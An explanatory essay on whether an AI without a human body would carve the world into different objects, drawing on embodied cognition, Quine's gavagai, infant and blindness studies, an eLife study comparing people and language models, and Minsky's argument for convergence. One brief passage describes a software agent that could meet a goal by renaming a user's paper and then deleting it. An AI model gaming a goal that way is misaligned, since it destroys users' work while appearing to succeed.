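# Would an AI system without a human body form a different ontology of objects, and how would we tell?

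## What would it mean for a machine to have a different ontology of objects?

In cognitive science and AI, an ontology is the set of things, kinds and properties that a mind or model uses to represent the world. The everyday human ontology includes mugs, tables, animals and tools. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how much of it comes from the world and how much from the people who use it, who have two hands, forward-facing eyes and a need to drink. Some expect any capable learner to arrive at roughly the same objects, because they think the world is really divided that way. The opposing thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* calls Conceptualization, is that the concepts an organism can acquire depend on its body, so organisms with different bodies would understand their surroundings differently. The dispute is partly testable because engineers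 can build learning machines with wheels instead of legs, or with no limbs at all.

### A mug on a kitchen table

Consider a mug of coffee on a kitchen table, and four artificial systems that have some dealings with it.

A text-only language model receives the mug as a word in a sentence. The network turns that word into a representation, an internal state that stands for the input and is in practice a long list of numbers. The numbers reflect which words appear around "mug" in human writing, such as "coffee", "handle", "chipped" and "dishwasher". The model lacks grounding, the connection of a concept to perception or action rather than to other words. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou holds that human concepts are entirely grounded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, a thought about a lake partly re-runs the sights, sounds and movements of earlier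 experiences of lakes, so the concept includes something like "allows me to swim within it". The text-only model has only words, and the connection between the word "lake" and lakes is arbitrary.

A video model is usually trained to predict missing or later frames. The part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, with or without the system's own actions, is its world model. If a video shows a brown mug, a good world model predicts that the brown patch of pixels will stay together when the camera moves, and will disappear behind a passing arm and come out on the other side. For any system, an object is whatever the system tracks as one thing that persists through time and has its own properties. So if the video model's internal state tracks the patch as one thing, the mug is an object for the model. But the model might predict the same frames from local textures and motions,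 with no state that corresponds to the whole mug.

A wheeled robot without hands has a camera too, but it also has an embodiment, meaning the particular senses, size, limbs and bodily needs through which a system meets the world. In *The Theory of Affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible for a given body. He measured affordances relative to the animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, for example, but knee height differs between a child and an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the hand has to span two opposite faces, so a larger object needs a handle. The robot has no hands, so the mug's handle affords it nothing. The table legs are obstacles to the robot, but the mug hardly matters to it unless the mug falls to the floor and becomes an obstacle too.

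A software agent's environment contains no physical objects. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes an early example, Rodney, which acted through commands that rename or compress files and sensed through commands that list a directory or count the words in a document. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a related agent that used network tools such as ftp, telnet and mail. Such agents can encounter a mug only as a photograph file, a line in an inventory or an order to a shop's server. Etzioni had already argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that software environments are real-world domains where researchers can study intelligence without the trouble of building robots. If he was right, a system without a human body may still have something that functions as a body.

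Keeping track of an object takes care even when the object is a file. A planner told to find the file called "core-dump" could rename somebody's paper "core-dump" and count the goal as met. A later command to delete that file would then destroy the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore added a kind of goal that Rodney has to meet by looking, without changing the thing it is looking for. A file, like a mug, stays the same thing when it is renamed, but unlike a mug, it can be duplicated exactly with one command.

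All four systems group things. A concept is a grouping that a system uses to classify, predict or act, and a category is the set of things it groups. Grouping things by use can produce different categories from grouping them by kind. In Gibson's example, a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer. He held that an animal can perceive such uses without assigning the stone to any fixed class.

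### Four grades of difference

The statement that these systems "see the mug differently" could mean several things, and they vary a great deal in strength.

The mildest difference would be one of detail within the same categories. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system for both legged and wheeled robots. The system estimates which of ten terrain classes each pixel of an image shows, then weights each class by how well the particular robot copes with it. The classes are the same for every robot, and only the weights differ. Philosophers similarly distinguish a concept from a conception, which is the set of typical features people associate with the concept. For example, "bachelor" means an unmarried man, and the idea that bachelors tend to be young is part of the conception.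 Critics of embodied concepts argue that how people grasp a pan is also part of the conception rather than the concept. If they are right, a handless robot could share the human concept of a mug while knowing less about mugs.

A stronger claim is that the machine draws the boundaries between categories in different places. *CrossTracer* (2026), another study of robot navigation, notes that different bodies can make different regions of the same scene feasible to cross, with examples including stairs, grass, curbs and narrow passages. If a small wheeled robot stored no terrain classes and only divided the scene into what it could and could not cross, it would put a curb, a doorstep and a fallen mug in the same category. People would group these items differently, though people and the robot could each learn the other's rule.

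An even stronger claim is that one side lacks a concept altogether. A handless robot that has never dealt with hands has no use for "handle". Most people have no single concept for files larger than ten megabytes that nobody has modified for more than a week, which Rodney could compress at midnight. Such a gap can be trivial, because a phrase fills it. It becomes serious when the side without the concept can't build that phrase from concepts it already has, for instance because the missing concept depends on a sense it lacks.

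In the most extreme case, there is no faithful translation. This covers two failures that are easy to confuse, and *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates both in terms of a system's internal states. Incommensurability, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made famous, means that two parties cannot fully map each other's claims into the same state representation, so they have no adequate translation. Indeterminacy, which comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, means that the same observations support several different sets of internal states, which leaves the parties with several translations and no basis for choosing one.

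The available kinds of evidence do not all reach the same grades.

| Kind of evidence | Differences it can bear on | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and similarity judgements, by people or models | Detail, boundaries | Leaves open whether the sorter tracks one enduring thing |
| Infants, and people with different limbs or senses | Boundaries, missing concepts | Everyone in the comparison has a human brain |
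| Representational similarity: the degree to which two systems arrange the same items in the same pattern of nearness | Detail, boundaries | A high overall score can hide a missing concept |
| Probes: small models that learn to read a chosen property out of another model's internal states | Human concepts that a machine lacks | A probe needs a property that somebody has already named |
| Systems that find objects by watching or acting | Boundaries, missing concepts | The designers' choices may have settled part of the answer |
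| Searches for machine concepts that people lack | Missing concepts on the human side | A concept that people can then learn was translatable after all |
| Theorems about when a translation must exist | No faithful translation | Real systems may not meet the assumptions |

### Four possible causes

The obvious explanation for a difference in ontology is the system's body and senses, but its goals, architecture (internal design) or training data could also explain it. A robot that sweeps the floor has reason to treat a fallen mug as an obstacle, while a robot with identical wheels that collects crockery has reason to treat it as cargo. Architecture affects how a system can represent the mug. In the navigation system of Capezzuto and colleagues, the decoder begins with a 14-by-14 grid of image features. No cell is reserved for a mug, so the grid can represent one only as a pattern in one or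 more cells. A design with one slot per object would push the system toward whole objects from the start. Training data could also change what counts as one object. A video model that had only ever seen mugs hanging from hooks might well treat mug and hook as a single thing.

A person and a wheeled robot differ in all of these respects at once, so we can't tell from comparing them which one is responsible for a difference in their ontologies. A useful experiment changes one respect and holds the others fixed. Capezzuto and colleagues come close to doing this for the body. They run the same image through the same network and change only the description of the robot, and the resulting maps of safe ground differ. However, the designers included that description so that the maps would depend on the robot. Their result shows that different bodies call for different valuations of the same terrain,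 but the experiment does not test whether a learner would invent different categories on its own.

### Human text as a confound

Training data raises a further difficulty, because most current systems have been trained on human writing. If a language model groups mugs with cups and not with bowling balls, that could be because any good learner would, or because the people who wrote the text do. The noun "mug" already reflects a decision about where one thing ends and the next begins. Labelled pictures also pass on human categories. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) describes supervised learning, in which engineers show a machine a succession of objects with their names, as teaching by pointing.

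Having a body is not enough for a robot to avoid this problem. The terrain classes that Capezzuto and colleagues use are text prompts. Another text-prompted model proposes which areas a robot could cross, and people correct the frames where the software's confidence is low. A vision-language model then scores how well a given robot handles each terrain, using sample images and a description of the robot in ordinary language. One of the four robot profiles had no driving records and entered the training through that description alone. The team warns that human judgement may not reflect the limits of a particular machine, and they also test their system against routes that robots physically drove.

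A model without a body can still describe sensibly what a body could do. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a vision-language model's assessment that a wheeled robot could cross a street's cobblestones with care but not its stone steps. The model has learned an affordance for a body it does not have, presumably from people who have pushed prams and suitcases. Software agents inherit human categories differently, because people designed the files, directories and mailboxes that make up their environment.

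Because text-trained models learn from human writing, their agreement with people is poor evidence that all minds converge on the same objects. Nor does it show that human concepts can form without a body, since the writers had bodies. Disagreement is more informative. If a model trained on an enormous quantity of human text still draws the boundaries of an object differently from people, something other than the text is probably responsible, although error has to be ruled out. Systems that learn from unlabelled video or from their own movements offer a cleaner test, but even then a person usually chose where to point the camera.

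### "Gavagai": why matching answers are not enough

Suppose a machine learned without any human text, yet its answers agreed with human ones on every test. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, gave the standard argument against concluding from such agreement that the machine had the human ontology, although he was writing about people.

Quine imagines a linguist among speakers of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a native says "Gavagai". On later occasions, the linguist says "Gavagai" and notes whether the native assents or dissents. Quine calls the stimulations that would prompt assent, together with those that would prompt dissent, the sentence's "stimulus meaning". In practice, this will not perfectly match the stimulus meaning of the English sentence "Rabbit". For example, the native might assent after a poor glimpse of an animal because he has recognised a local fly, unknown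 to the linguist, that hovers around rabbits. Even if the match were perfect, the linguist would know when to say "Gavagai" without knowing what kind of thing a gavagai is.

"Gavagai" might refer to a whole, enduring rabbit, a rabbit stage (a brief segment of a rabbit's history), or an undetached rabbit part. Quine adds the scattered total of all rabbits, and rabbithood, a universal that each rabbit manifests. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so anyone who points at one has pointed at them all. A few more trials will resolve an ordinary ambiguity, such as whether "Gavagai" means "White" or "Animal", but no number of trials will separate rabbits from rabbit stages because, as *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) emphasises, the rival meanings always apply to the same stimuli.

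The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why Quine thought the linguist could not settle what "gavagai" refers to by asking. Suppose the linguist points to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and says in the native language, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" A yes would seem to rule out rabbit parts, since an ear is not a foot. But Quine replies that this assumes the linguist has correctly translated "is the same as". If the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes also fits rabbit parts, so changing the translation of one expression makes up for changing the translation of the other. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection that such questions can rule out alternative translations, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard sided with Quine, arguing that some alternative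 will always survive, however unnatural it looks.

A video model might label as "mug" exactly the images that people would. Internally, it might track one enduring mug across frames, or it might register a new mug-appearance in each frame, which is close to a working model of Quine's rabbit stages. The labels would be the same either way. Quine granted that conditioning experiments can reveal what even a speechless animal treats as similar, but held that they leave open numerical identity, or whether there is one thing here or two. By the same reasoning, sorting tasks and measures of representational similarity show what a system treats as similar, but much less about what it counts as a single object.

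Quine himself went further and concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replied that translation remains undetermined even after the whole truth about nature has been settled. The dispute continues, but comparing machines with people requires only the more modest claim that identical answers are compatible with different ontologies, whether or not there is always a fact about which ontology a system has.

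People do translate foreign languages without trouble from rabbit stages, because they assume, in Quine's words, that the native is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages. Quine later gave that sort of assumption some biological support. According to *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024), he appealed to evolution to explain how human standards of perceptual similarity came to fit one another's environment and the trends in it. A machine does not share that evolutionary history. For a machine, the assumption that makes translation between humans safe is itself in dispute, and fluent conversation does not settle it. *Concept Alignment* (2024) uses the gavagai case to make the general point that taking part in a conversation does not by itself give access to the concepts the other party intends.

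Unlike the field linguist, researchers can examine the machine's internal states. They can check whether a single state persists while the mug is hidden behind a box, and whether altering that state changes the model's predictions about the mug when it reappears. A test like this could distinguish two systems that give the same answers on ordinary scenes. A follower of Quine might respond that reading any internal state as "the same mug" already involves choosing a translation. Perhaps so, but if one reading keeps predicting what the system does in new situations, while its rivals need a fresh adjustment each time, researchers have a good practical reason to prefer it, though still no proof that it is correct.

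## How far do human concepts of objects depend on the human body?

If people owe their ontology of objects to what they do with their bodies, a four-month-old should have very little of it, because she is only beginning to reach for things. Empiricist philosophers and psychologists mostly expected this. According to Elizabeth Spelke's *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), they held that infants at first see only the visible fragments of a scene, and learn which fragments belong together by handling things and moving around them. Infants cannot answer questions about objects, but Spelke, a developmental psychologist, found evidence that they have a basic notion of an object before they can do much handling. This notion does not yet include more specific concepts, such as mug or tool. Most of the evidence on how far those concepts depend on the body comes from adults, including some born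 without sight or without hands.

### What infants take an object to be

Spelke proposes that infants pick out objects using a few principles about how material bodies move. Cohesion means that an object is a connected whole, so a mug's handle moves with the rest of the mug. Continuity means that an object follows a connected path through space and time, so the mug cannot get from the table to the sink without passing through the places in between. Solidity means that two objects never occupy the same place at once, and contact means that objects act on each other only when they touch. None of these principles is stated in terms of hands, uses or kinds, and they apply to a stone as well as to a mug.

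In her 1990 paper, Spelke derived continuity and solidity from the more basic principles of cohesion and boundedness. Under cohesion, two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them. Points can be connected only while they exist, so all the points on an object must exist for as long as someone observes it. If the observer also represents each point as moving continuously, the whole object must move on a connected path, which is continuity. Under boundedness, two surface points lie on different objects only if no such path links them. No boundary can separate a point from itself, so two objects cannot share a point. If the observer also represents at most one surface point at each location, two objects cannot overlap, which is solidity.

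To find out whether infants use such principles, psychologists measure how long they look at things. Infants look less and less at a repeated display, a process called habituation, and afterwards look longer at whatever seems most different from it. Philip Kellman and Spelke tested four-month-olds this way, using a rod with a block in front of its middle. They repeated the display until an infant's looking time had fallen by half, then removed the block and alternated between a complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them, for six trials in all. An infant who had perceived the partly hidden rod as two separate pieces should find the complete rod new and look longer at it. To check whether one test display was simply more interesting, they showed both to other infants who had not been habituated to the partly hidden rod.

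When the two visible ends had moved together behind the block, infants looked longer at the broken rod, as if they had taken the original to be a single thing. When the rod had stayed still, they looked equally at both. Infants saw the visible parts of an irregular object in mixed colours as connected just as readily as those of a plain one. In a later experiment, Kellman, Spelke and the psychologist Henry Gleitman put infants in a moving chair, so that the image of a stationary rod shifted in their view. The infants did not see that rod as connected, but they did when the rod moved with the chair, although its image hardly shifted. Infants evidently respond to the movement of things in the room rather than the movement of images in the eye.

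The infants' notion of an object differs from the adult one. Three-month-olds treated two motionless, touching objects as one unit even when they differed in colour, texture and shape, whereas adults saw two. By the same reasoning, an infant should treat a mug on a table as part of the table until somebody lifts it. Spelke concedes that her principles cannot separate a horse from its rider while the two move together, and that people must tell them apart by recognising kinds of things.

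Quine doubted that experiments on speechless animals could show whether they count one thing or two. An experiment by Spelke and Roberta Kestenbaum comes close to measuring counting. Four-month-olds watched an object disappear behind one screen and, after a pause, saw an object come out from behind a second screen, with nothing crossing the gap between them. They then looked longer at a display of one object than infants who had not seen this, as though they had concluded that there were two. Differences in kind do not seem to help infants count objects at first. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes a study in which Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out in turn from opposite sides of a single screen. When the screen went up, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and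 the shoe looked different, but they did not use the difference to work out how many things there were.

### Looking and reaching give different answers

Critics of this picture can point to Jean Piaget's finding, recounted in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, that infants do not search by hand for hidden objects until they are between seven and a half and nine months old. Piaget concluded that younger infants do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Even when infants begin to search, they repeatedly look in places that the object could not have reached.

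Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) tested this disagreement in *Early knowledge of object motion*. According to the "knowledge in action" thesis, infants' conceptions of objects guide their actions, so their actions reveal those conceptions. Infants act in line with inertia, the principle that an unobstructed object moves smoothly without abrupt turns, before they act in line with continuity. By two months, their eyes follow a moving object along a smooth path, and at about four months they reach for where it is heading. If the thesis is right, infants should know about inertia earlier and more firmly than about continuity.

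The rival "core knowledge" thesis holds that the earliest principles remain central to human reasoning throughout life. Adults never seem to violate continuity when they predict where things will go, but they make mistakes about inertia. Some believe that an object dropped from a moving carrier falls straight down. If the thesis is right, an understanding of continuity should therefore appear before an understanding of inertia.

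The experimenters rolled a ball diagonally across a small table until it disappeared under a screen. Once an infant was used to seeing the ball appear in one far corner, they rolled it from a different starting point. When they raised the screen, the ball was either in a new corner, in line with its path, or in the familiar corner, which it could have reached only by making a right-angled turn. The impossible result was the familiar one, so a preference for novelty would not make infants look longer at it. Infants of four and a half, six and eight months tended to look longer at the new corner. Those of ten and twelve months looked about equally at both, so no age group looked longer at the impossible result.

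In another experiment, a barrier blocked the way to the familiar corner, so the ball could be there only if it had passed through something solid. This time infants looked longer at the impossible result. The median infant gave it 57 per cent of the looking time at six months and about 60 per cent at ten months, compared with 43 and 45 per cent for the impossible turn. The differences are modest and the groups small (sixteen infants at each age in the barrier experiment), but they go in the direction that the core knowledge thesis predicts. Earlier studies had found that infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a ball seemed to have passed through a barrier. A final experiment found some signs that infants begin to grasp inertia at eight to ten months.

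Several months before infants search for hidden objects, they therefore appear to expect those objects to persist. This counts against the idea that people acquire the basic notion of an object by manipulating things. Manipulation may still contribute, and *What Does Dorsal Cortex Contribute to Perception?* cites several studies which argue that grasping guides what infants learn about objects and their properties. The review also notes that nobody had yet systematically tracked perception and motor skill together as they develop across ages.

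Other animals provide more direct evidence, since even an infant who cannot yet reach has a human body. Spelke reports that newborn babies and newly hatched chicks also represent objects that move behind others. Newborns perceive a partly hidden rod as complete if it moves in rapid jumps, the sort of motion that an evolutionarily old part of the brain processes. Chicks have no hands, so the principles can hardly depend on human limbs. But Spelke thinks that chicks and people inherited the same ancient system from their common ancestors. A machine that learns from scratch inherits no such system unless its designers build one in. For machines, these studies therefore show only that a system does not need hands to represent objects as persisting and excluding one another, though it may need either a long evolutionary history or a great deal of suitable experience.

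Spelke favours a proposal by the computational scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum that the system works like the physics engine of a video game, a program that uses the positions, sizes, masses and motions of objects at one moment to calculate their positions at the next. In this report's terms, this is a world model with objects already in it. An infant with such a model could run it forwards to predict where a hidden ball will go, or backwards to infer a property she cannot see, such as the ball's weight.

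People can also treat these early principles as defaults and override them when they have reason to. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports experiments in which adults and children aged four to six watched animated events that violated solidity, continuity or contact. A few such examples were enough to change their predictions about new events on the screen. People know that cartoons are not bound by ordinary physics, so these predictions may not reflect what they expect of a real mug.

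### Does body size divide objects into two kinds?

A learner can track a mug as one lasting thing without having the concept of a mug, which involves drinking and holding and so depends more obviously on the body. Gibson wrote that a detached object must be comparable in size to an animal for the animal to do anything with it. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, eLife, 2024) tested a version of this idea.

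Researchers showed 528 people in China pictures of everyday objects, nine at a time, and asked which ones a person could sit on, grasp, throw and so on. The analysis used 24 inanimate objects and 14 actions. Each object had 14 percentages, one for each action, which the researchers used to calculate how similar any two objects were in the actions they afforded. They sorted the objects into size classes and compared each class with the next larger one.

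Neighbouring size classes were mostly similar, with correlations above 0.45 (1 would mean identical patterns, and 0 no relation). The similarity dropped to about zero between objects averaging 77 centimetres across and those averaging 146 centimetres, a break within the range of human body sizes. People mainly said they could grasp, hold and throw the smaller objects and sit or stand on the larger ones.

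That could be a coincidence, so the team asked other volunteers to imagine being the size of a cat or an elephant. In the cat group, the break moved down by one size class, a statistically significant change. In the elephant group, it seemed to move up, but the change fell short of the usual threshold for significance. The volunteers had never been the size of a cat, so they must have worked out what such a body could do instead of remembering it. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that affordances do not come exclusively from sensory and motor experience. However, the instructions changed only the size of the imagined body, so most people presumably still imagined having human hands.

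The team then asked several language models the same questions in words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed a dip in similarity at the same point as people. For both, the drop from the next smaller pair of size classes was significant, but the recovery on the larger side was not. A separate test of the dip's depth was significant for GPT-4 and marginal for GPT-3.5. Two older and smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, showed no reliable break. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how large a body it would have, it answered that it could be the size of an average adult, about 168 centimetres tall.

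In a review published with Feng and colleagues' paper, one reviewer pointed out that written descriptions of actions mostly concern what humans do, so the models' break may just reflect the statistics of human text. The team largely agrees, and suggests that the models inherited a human "body schema" through language. The result illustrates the confound that human writing introduces. A warehouse robot three metres tall might get the wrong boundary from such a model.

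eLife's editors called the findings valuable but the evidence "incomplete", the journal's term for data that only partially support a paper's main claims. One reviewer objected that 24 objects and 14 actions were too few to reveal a general principle, and that size goes together with other properties that could explain the result. The reviewer also rejected the claim that the imagination experiment showed a causal link, because the cat and elephant groups were made up of different people, who might have differed beforehand. The choice of actions is also a concern, because the list deliberately ran from movements of a hand or foot to movements of the whole body, which could produce a break at whatever size the hand actions stop being possible.

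Feng and colleagues also suggest that people perceive things beyond the break as part of the background, not as objects. Brain scans of twelve people offer some support, showing activity related to affordances for a bottle and a football but not for a bed or a piano. But the main experiment asked people what they could do with a piano, not whether a piano is one thing. By Spelke's principles, a piano is one thing because it is cohesive and solid and keeps its identity when movers carry it out of sight. The study gives some evidence that body size affects how people group objects by use, and much weaker evidence that it affects what they count as an object.

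### Learning about colour and shape without sight

If a language model can learn from text what hands can do, a blind person may be able to learn from conversation what things look like. Blind adults know, for instance, that red is more like orange than like blue. John Locke expected them to learn less. He thought that a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow while supposing that "yellow" named their texture.

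*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with sighted people. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, once each by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sorting correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, and flamingos and pigs as pink ones, but blind people formed no such groups.

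If blind people mainly remembered descriptions that sighted people had given them, they should have done best on whatever is easiest to describe. Colour was by far the easiest, since sighted people used fewer words for their colour piles and agreed on them more. But the blind and sighted groups differed most on colour. The researchers concluded that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Somebody who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings, but not that they have red breasts. When sorting by colour, blind people also tended to put biologically related animals together, which sighted people did not.

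Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that sighted people's talk gives blind people little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If so, blind people's poor knowledge of these colours might show only that nobody had told them. The disagreement also matters for text-trained models, because a colour term can be easy to use but still rare where a learner needs it.

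Blind people may know less than sighted people about the colours of particular objects, but they have a similar understanding of how colour depends on the kind of object. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a later study by Kim and colleagues in which only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted participants did. Both groups, however, expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The groups also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, which none of them could have seen or heard about before. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, told the National Eye Institute (2021) that talking to people conveys an in-depth understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary colour facts.

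A newer experiment shows how such an inference might work. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind and sighted people how many colours various artefacts probably have. Half were artefacts that benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half were similar artefacts that don't, such as an instruction manual. Both groups gave more colours to the artefacts that benefit from them, by about the same margin. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. A text-only version of GPT-4 also gave those artefacts more colours, but its estimates matched each group's less closely than the two groups' estimates matched each other.

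People can learn an object's shape by touch, but not its colour. Peelen, He and colleagues (2014) asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar 33 familiar objects were in shape, and the two groups gave very similar answers (*Nonvisual and visual object shape representations in occipitotemporal cortex*). Blind and sighted people's concepts can differ more for things that are hard to handle. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that in the animal study, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted ranked bears above cows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used silent gestures as often as sighted people for objects that people can manipulate, but less often for animals and non-manipulable objects.

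Most of these differences are in detail, and the one in the colour piles is in boundaries. The studies give little sign of a missing concept. Blind people know that colour is a property of physical things, that only eyes can detect it and that it often serves a purpose. They may lack an experience that sighted people associate with the word, and philosophers disagree about whether that experience is part of the concept. These findings don't show that a missing sense makes little difference to every learner, because blind people grow up among sighted people and speak their language. A text-trained model also learns from sighted people's language. A community that had never had sight might have no concept of colour at all.

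Blind and sighted people know much the same things, but brain scans suggest that their brains store some of this knowledge differently. Harvard Gazette's *Making sense of how the blind 'see' color* (2019) reports work by Ella Striem-Amit, Alfonso Caramazza, Xiaoying Wang and Yanchao Bi on how people born blind understand things they cannot perceive, such as rainbows and the colour red. Blind people share an understanding of these things with sighted people but experience them differently. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang, Bi and colleagues found that some brain regions hold knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while a region in the left temporal lobe holds it in both groups. They infer that the brain stores some knowledge in a form derived from the senses and other knowledge in a form derived from language and reasoning. If they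 are right, sighted people store the fact that roses are red in both forms and blind people store it in only one, a difference that questionnaires would not reveal.

An ideal experiment would change only the visual input, but blindness also changes how the brain works. In people born blind, the occipital lobe, which sighted people use for vision, responds to language, according to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*.

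### When touch and sight first meet

In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch would recognise them by sight when first able to see. In a study published in 2011, Richard Held and colleagues tested this with five children, aged between 8 and 17, who had gained useful sight through treatment. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* reports that the children could tell objects apart by sight but could not match them to the objects they knew by touch. Held's team found that the ability to match them then developed rapidly.

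The result seems to clash with one of Spelke's. She and Arlette Streri gave four-month-olds two rings to hold under a cloth, one in each hand. For some infants the rings moved independently, and for others they moved only as a rigid pair. When the infants then saw pictures of joined and separate rings, those who had felt independent rings looked longer at the joined ones, and the others looked longer at the separate ones. But these infants had already had four months of vision, and they carried over the number of objects from touch to sight, whereas the older children had to match a particular shape. Number may carry over easily because both senses supply a single system for finding objects, as Spelke suspects, while shape may require experience of seeing and touching the same things.

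This suggests that two machines with different sensors might agree on how many objects are in front of them before they agree on what those objects are like. It also suggests that a learner needs both kinds of input for a time before it can connect them.

### How much of a concept is in the body?

The evidence so far bears on a long dispute about embodied cognition, which involves a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that a concept consists of sensory and motor states. In the best-known version, Barsalou's, thinking of a lake partly re-runs earlier experiences of lakes. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson extended the idea to abstract thought, which they believe people build from bodily experience through metaphors, such as describing cheerful people as "up". In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), they asked what "up" could mean to a spherical being living outside any gravitational field.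 If the strong claim is true, a system with a very different body could not have human concepts, whatever it read.

The weak claim is that concepts have a core that is not specific to any sense or limb, while sensory and motor knowledge enriches them and helps people apply them. On this view, a robot without hands could share the human concept of a mug.

The action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002, was for years a favourite piece of evidence for the strong claim. People read sentences and moved a hand towards or away from themselves to indicate whether each one made sense. They were faster when the movement matched the meaning, for instance when they moved the hand towards themselves after reading that somebody had given them a pen, so understanding the sentence seemed to involve preparing the movement. In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues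 published a preregistered attempt by 18 laboratories to repeat one version of the experiment. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was essentially zero. This removes one of the most cited pieces of evidence for embodied cognition and gives reason for caution about other findings that nobody has repeated on the same scale, though it does not refute embodied cognition, which never rested on one experiment.

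Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza had argued in 2008 that even reliable effects of this sort would not establish the strong claim. If reading the word "hammer" activates the parts of the brain that control the hand, that activity might be part of understanding the word. It might also spread to the motor system after the reader has understood the word, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell but did not need to salivate to recognise it. Mahon and Caramazza proposed that concepts are abstract but interact with sensory and motor systems, which supply the particular content that a concept has on a given occasion. Their view is a form of the weak claim. To decide between it and the strong claim, researchers need to know what happens to a concept when a person has never been able to make the relevant movement.

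Some theorists hold that people understand another person's action by simulating it in their own motor system. If so, people who have never had arms should have difficulty understanding arm movements, because they cannot simulate them in this way. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested this in eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth. Despite some variation between individuals, these people perceived, predicted and remembered arm and hand movements as efficiently as people with typical arms did.

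In most people, pictures of hands and pictures of tools activate overlapping areas of the visual cortex. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) tested whether this overlap comes from years of holding tools by scanning five people born without hands. Four of them showed the usual overlap. The researchers concluded that it depends largely on inherited connections and does not require the experience of using hands.

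These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each person builds the concept of a tool from the movements of their own hands. A defender of the strong claim could answer that all five people had motor experience of tools because they used them with their feet. If the researchers are right that inherited connections explain the results, the bodies of a person's ancestors may matter even where the person's own body does not. A wheeled robot has no limb to use in place of a hand and no such inherited connections, so people born without hands are a poor guide to how the robot would understand a mug on its own.

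## Would any intelligent mind arrive at the same objects?

Everyone in the studies of blindness and missing limbs had a human brain. Philosophers have had to rely on argument to discuss minds that share no ancestry with people, and their examples have mostly been aliens. Many of their arguments apply equally to machines, because they concern a mind's limits, interests and senses. The arguments for convergence give better reason to think that a capable mind will have some notion of an object than to think that it will pick out mugs and tables.

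### Minsky: limited minds need objects

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He gave two reasons for this similarity, which he called economics and sparseness.

The economic argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it has to reuse what it learns, even though no two situations are alike in every respect. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets (2 to the power of 50), and a learner that gave them all equal weight would never meet the same thing twice. It needs to group features so that some of the groups are predictable, and Minsky calls these predictable groups objects. To act on its predictions, it also needs causes, which are features that help it predict the results of actions,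 and it needs goals to manage its time.

Minsky imagines a critic who asks why aliens couldn't perceive a whole scene at once, without breaking it into things. He replies that such a mind would learn very little, and compares it to a memory made of holograms, in which two records match only if the entire scenes are almost identical. A mind that divides a scene into parts can apply all its machinery to each part in turn. The hologram comparison is a little dated, since today's neural networks spread information over many numbers and can still find a mug in a cluttered kitchen. But they too have to rely on patterns that recur from scene to scene.

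However, Minsky's notion of an "object" requires very little. A smell that reliably accompanies warmth would qualify, as would a weather front. The economic argument gives good reason to expect that a capable learner will group features, but it doesn't show which groups the learner will form.

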